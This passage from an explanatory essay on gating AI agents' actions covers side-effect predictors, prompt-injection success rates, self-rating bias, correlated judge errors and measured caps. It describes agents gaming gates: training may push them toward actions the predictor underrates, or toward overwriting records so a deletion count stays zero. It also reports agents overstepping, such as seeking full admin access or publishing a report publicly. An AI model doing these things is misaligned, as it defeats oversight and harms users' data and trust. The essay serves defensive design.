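Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. The restriction is a bigger problem for a predictor. A classifier that checks whether the user authorized an action can often decide from the user's words, but a predictor that estimates what `make clean` will delete needs to read the Makefile. The documents that improve a prediction can also mislead the predictor. One compromise is to give the predictor facts that software has extracted,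 such as row counts, file sizes and backup dates, since it is much harder to manipulate a predictor with a number than with a page of text.

How often text from outside gets past such a model depends on the system. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent in Codex, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded when it had full access and 5.8% when Auto-review checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about auto mode itself. The attackers had also prepared the scenarios against an older Claude model, and attacks aimed at the newer ones might have succeeded more often.

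Another reply is to give each type of tool a minimum score, which text can't change:

```
minimum = {"edit_file": 2, "send_email": 3, "drop_table": 5}
score = max(prediction.irreversibility, minimum[action.tool])
```

With a threshold of 4, the minimum score of 5 for dropping a table blocks every attempt, whatever the predictor reports. The minimum of 3 for emails doesn't change which emails the cap blocks. An email scored at 2 is raised to 3 and still passes, and one scored at 4 would be blocked anyway. A minimum can change the cap's decision only if it is at or above the threshold, and then it blocks every use of the tool. A minimum below the threshold is more useful in a gate with two limits. If the code refused actions scored 4 or 5 and sent those scored 3 to a person, that person would see every email the code didn't refuse.

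A fixed rule can also depend on a model to decide when it applies. Claude Code has "hard denies", categories of action that its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These rules have no exceptions, but the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs to one of the categories.

### Self-preference and shared errors

Khan's program uses one model throughout, so that model might rate its own work too leniently, or it might lack the same facts each time.

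*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate their own work more leniently. Models wrote a code change or took an action, then rated how correct or risky it was. In some runs, the model gave the rating in the same reply or the next one. In others, it received the same code change or action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, so any difference in the ratings came from how the work was presented.

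Ten models often rated work more favourably when they had just produced it. Ratings given in a new conversation separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the reply after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did both in the same reply. The most extreme cases involved an assistant that leaked confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

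Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the structure of the conversation. More time for reasoning did not reliably reduce it, but starting a new conversation largely did. *Dry-Run* makes a separate call for each form, so its predictor probably avoids most of the bias. A developer who saved money by asking for the score at the end of the proposal would lose that benefit.

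The bias is easy to overlook in testing. When models rated code that another model had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats where the bias had appeared. A team that set its threshold using the miss rate on a fixed set of examples could therefore find that the gate missed more of its own agent's mistakes than the test predicted. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in long sessions with current agents is uncertain.

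A new conversation does nothing about shared ignorance. To deal with that, the shop could ask two different models for a score and use the higher one, so that a dangerous action gets through only if both underrate it. If both have a miss rate of m and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones), then:

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If m is 5% and the errors are unrelated, this is 0.25%, one-twentieth of the figure for one predictor. But language models' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

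| Correlation between the errors | Chance that both predictors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.21, the average among ten judges using smaller models | 1.2% |
| 0.56, the average among the three leading models | 2.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

If models' predictions of harm were as strongly correlated as these judgments, a second leading model would catch less than half of what the first one misses. Judging answers is a different task from scoring commands, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

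Adding more models helps less and less. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. It doesn't mean that three or four judges would do equally well.

Switching to another developer's model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within one company's leading models (0.40) as between companies (0.42). Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with only two judges of a cheaper and faster kind. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that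 one of those judges had made confidently.

Errors were least correlated, at 0.07, when a leading model was paired with a small, openly available one. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time on the same test, so a gate that always used the higher of the two scores would wrongly block many harmless actions. Even if two good predictors each wrongly blocked only 5% of harmless actions, the gate would block between 5% and 10% of them.

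### Agents that come to favour low scores

Companies train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks. If the gate blocks an action during training, the agent earns no reward unless it finds another way to finish the task. Over time, the agent may favour actions with low predicted side effects. Some of these will be safer, which is the purpose of the gate. Others will be actions whose side effects the predictor underestimates, and the reward is the same for both.

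The miss rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the predictor. Suppose again that a predictor misses five dangerous commands out of 100. If training leads the agent to repeat whatever let it finish, its later mistakes will look more like those five, even if the agent doesn't intend this. Once the predictor always underrates half of the agent's dangerous commands and still misses 5% of the rest, the miss rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 53%, even though the predictor and the threshold haven't changed.

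OpenAI writes that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to "treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle" (quoted in Claw Times). It therefore gives the approval decision to a separate reviewer with a narrower job. OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game that reviewer, and stops a run after repeated refusals. These precautions show that the company considers the problem plausible, but not how common it is. The closest experimental evidence comes from the Qwen team's world model, which learned to praise its own output because praise raised its ratings.

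A developer who trains an agent can leave the gate's score out of the reward and train without the gate, in a disposable environment where mistakes do no damage. A company that buys a finished agent can't control how it was trained, but it can measure the miss rate again for each new version, using the agent's recent commands. A weaker form of selection remains even without training, because a gate that sends actions back for revision lets through only the revisions with low scores.

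Agents can get around measured limits too. If a cap counts only deleted rows, an agent might overwrite customer records with blank values, and the count would stay at zero. The shop would have to count changed rows as well. This gap is easier to close than a predictor's blind spots, because people can read the code to see what it counts but can't list in advance the commands a predictor will underrate.

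### A second cap, and what the prediction still adds

These replies all reduce the miss rate, but none brings it to zero. To limit the harm when the prediction is wrong, the gate needs a second cap on a measured effect, such as the shop's limit of 100 rows per call. This cap must apply to every action that passes the first one. A wrong prediction can then block a safe action, but it can't let an action exceed the row limit. This protection is lost if a developer lets actions with low scores skip the second check to save time.

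The second cap covers only what code can count and cancel. It does nothing about a sent email that contains someone's medical details, and the shop still depends on a model or a person to handle harms like that.

A cap on quantity can't stop every harmful action, which is the strongest reason to keep the prediction as well. Anthropic describes three actions by its employees' agents that the auto mode classifier stopped. In the first, an agent was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. A limit on the number of units would have stopped that too. In the second, an upload to an internal drive had failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The last two involved one report and one role,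 so no limit on quantity would have stopped them. A rule about public sites or administrator roles could have, but only if somebody had foreseen the case.

A prediction can also explain a refusal. Cursor uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent and sends the reviewer's explanation back to the agent, which can often narrow the action or choose another tool. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Explanations probably account for some of the benefit Zhao and colleagues measured in office workflows, where an enforced gate based on predictions raised the safety scores of all four agents.

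In the shop example, the measured cap can report only that the command would delete 5,000 rows and the limit is 100. With no other information, the agent may split the deletion into smaller batches that use the same wrong condition. A predictor that compares the command with the request might also report that the command checks the sign-up date, while the employee asked about the last order, so the agent can correct the command.
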